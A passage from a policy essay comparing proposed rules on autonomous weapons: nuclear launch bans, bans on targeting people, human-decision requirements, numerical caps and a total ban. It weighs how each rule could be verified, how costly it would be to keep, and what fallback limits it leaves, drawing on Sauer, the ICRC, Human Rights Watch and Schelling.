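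The phrase "without a new human decision" is another weak point. An operator could press a button every 29 minutes to renew the search without learning anything new about the area. A stricter rule could require him to look at a new image first, or require the drone to return. Under jamming, either requirement would end many searches early, and a drone that cannot return would be lost.

An army that exceeds a 30-minute cap on searches can propose a new cap of 45 minutes, an hour or two hours, each a round number that an enemy might accept. None is much more convincing than the others, so the limit would probably keep moving. But caps would help domestic auditors a great deal, who could tell from a flight log that a search lasted 31 minutes.

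### A total ban on autonomous weapons

In 2016 Sauer thought a total ban on autonomous weapons was the best outcome, provided states could verify it. Nobody yet had such weapons as he defined them, so a ban could save everyone the cost of an arms race. Fourteen countries had called for a preventive ban since 2013.

Even then, he thought a ban could reasonably exempt weapons that protect human life by shooting only at incoming munitions. He classed the Phalanx gun as automatic, not autonomous, but conceded that the distinction was artificial because autonomy is a continuum. He also noted that the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the British Brimstone could already select targets by themselves in the last phase of flight. A ban that covered them would have required two leading military powers to give up or modify weapons they had already built.

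By 2021 Sauer had concluded that trying to define a banned category was a mistake from the start, because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions and they are not visible from the outside. He now preferred a graded standard, a positive duty to keep meaningful human control. The leading humanitarian organisations do not ask for a total ban either. The ICRC's advocacy paper describes wide support for a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest.

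The ban would now greatly reduce military capability. Ships would lose their automatic defences unless the ban exempted them, and air forces would lose their weapons that seek out radars. The exemptions would also give states fallback positions if the ban failed. "Only against munitions" could become "only in defence", and then "only against equipment", which Sauer listed in 2016 as a possible compromise.

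### The five rules compared

The table rates each rule on five tests. A rule is simple if people can apply it without judging matters of degree, and familiar if armies already follow it or something like it. A rule passes the last test if a state that broke it slightly could not expect the enemy to accept a new limit nearby.

| Rule | Simple | Already familiar | Visible when broken | Cheap to keep | No obvious second stopping place |
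|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A human decision for every target | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Numerical caps on time and area | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Total ban on autonomous weapons | No | No | Partly | No | No |

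The nuclear rule is the strongest of these proposals, mainly because it only requires states to keep doing what they already say they do. It is also the clearest, but like many earlier bans, it covers what armies can most easily do without, and not the drones and target lists they use now.

The ban on targeting people has a few difficult borderline cases, but anyone who sees "soldier" on a drone's target list can recognize a breach without judging a matter of degree. A breach is also somewhat easier to prove, because an enemy who captures the drone may be able to read the list. Breaches of the rule requiring a human decision for every target are usually not visible, because a wreck seldom shows whether anyone approved the strike. A recovered flight log might reveal a breach of a cap, and a drone with no radio receiver might reveal a breach of a total ban.

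The rating for lost military advantage is the most likely to change. An army whose software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer still gives up fairly little by obeying the ban on targeting people, but it would give up much more if the software improved. The ICRC uses the history of exploding bullets and blinding lasers to argue that states should act before a weapon is in use, since full compliance is easier when nobody has to give anything up. The low military value of those weapons probably helped the bans too, but the argument for acting early still applies.

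A nearby second limit, the subject of the last test, makes a breach more tempting, because a state that breaks the first limit can hope to stop at the second. But it can also limit the damage, as it did with tear gas in Vietnam. Someone who expects a rule to fail might therefore prefer one with a good fallback, such as the ban on targeting people, which could shrink to a ban that exempts sealed border zones. Caps make a breach tempting without limiting the damage, because they offer many fallbacks and no good reason to stop at any of them.

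### Fixed prohibitions inside a wider standard

Most serious proposals combine fixed rules with flexible standards. Human Rights Watch's model treaty has a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, a few prohibitions, and a list of positive obligations for all other weapons that select their own targets. Its structure follows the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which first requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and then prohibits particular kinds of attack. For governments that will not accept a comprehensive treaty, Chang suggests prohibiting a few high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and covering the rest with non-binding technical standards and national laws. The Senate draft also places its nuclear prohibition within a framework based on "appropriate levels of human judgment".

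The prohibition and the standard could serve different purposes. An enemy who captures a drone can check it against a prohibition, while lawyers and auditors at home can apply a standard to the many cases the prohibition misses. Human Rights Watch expects clear prohibitions to make monitoring easier and to create a stigma around the weapon, one that influences even states outside the treaty. It expects that the general duty would close loopholes.

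A new prohibition helps only if it forbids something that existing law allows. The draft that the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems considered in December 2025 would prohibit using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, but the laws of war already prohibit attacking civilians with any weapon. An army that obeys those laws could comply with the clause without changing anything it does.

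A ban may also be read as permitting whatever it leaves out. Governments often rely on the principle, associated with a 1927 judgment in the Lotus case, that a state may do what international law does not forbid. If Congress leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting and then bans AI only from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, a future official could argue that Congress meant to allow AI in targeting. The ICRC points out that the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons against vehicles and equipment. It says this to reassure governments, but the same fact suggests that the stigma on one weapon does not readily extend to similar weapons.

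The American record on mines partly supports both views. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2014 it gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. It dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and agreed in November 2024 to send such mines to Ukraine. The stigma the treaty attached to mines may have influenced a government that never joined, but that influence did not last once an ally was in a major war.

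Drafters can reduce the risk of licensing by stating that the general duty still applies to whatever the treaty does not prohibit. This would prevent the crudest version of the argument, that anything not prohibited is allowed, but an army under pressure could still concentrate on what the prohibitions leave free. In an earlier example, an army doubled its search time, bought faster drones and added trucks to its targets, which together multiplied its expected false matches by sixteen. A ban on targeting people would have allowed all three changes, and a cap on search time would have prevented only the first, leaving an eightfold increase.

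Combining several rules raises another concern. Schelling warned that an enemy who sees one limit fail will trust the others less, so an ambitious treaty that failed in the first month of a war might weaken the nuclear rule too. But the nuclear rule might survive, as the rule against gas did in Europe in the Second World War after the limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities had failed. Even so, a government that cares most about the nuclear rule has some reason to keep it in a separate agreement, as Biden and Xi did.
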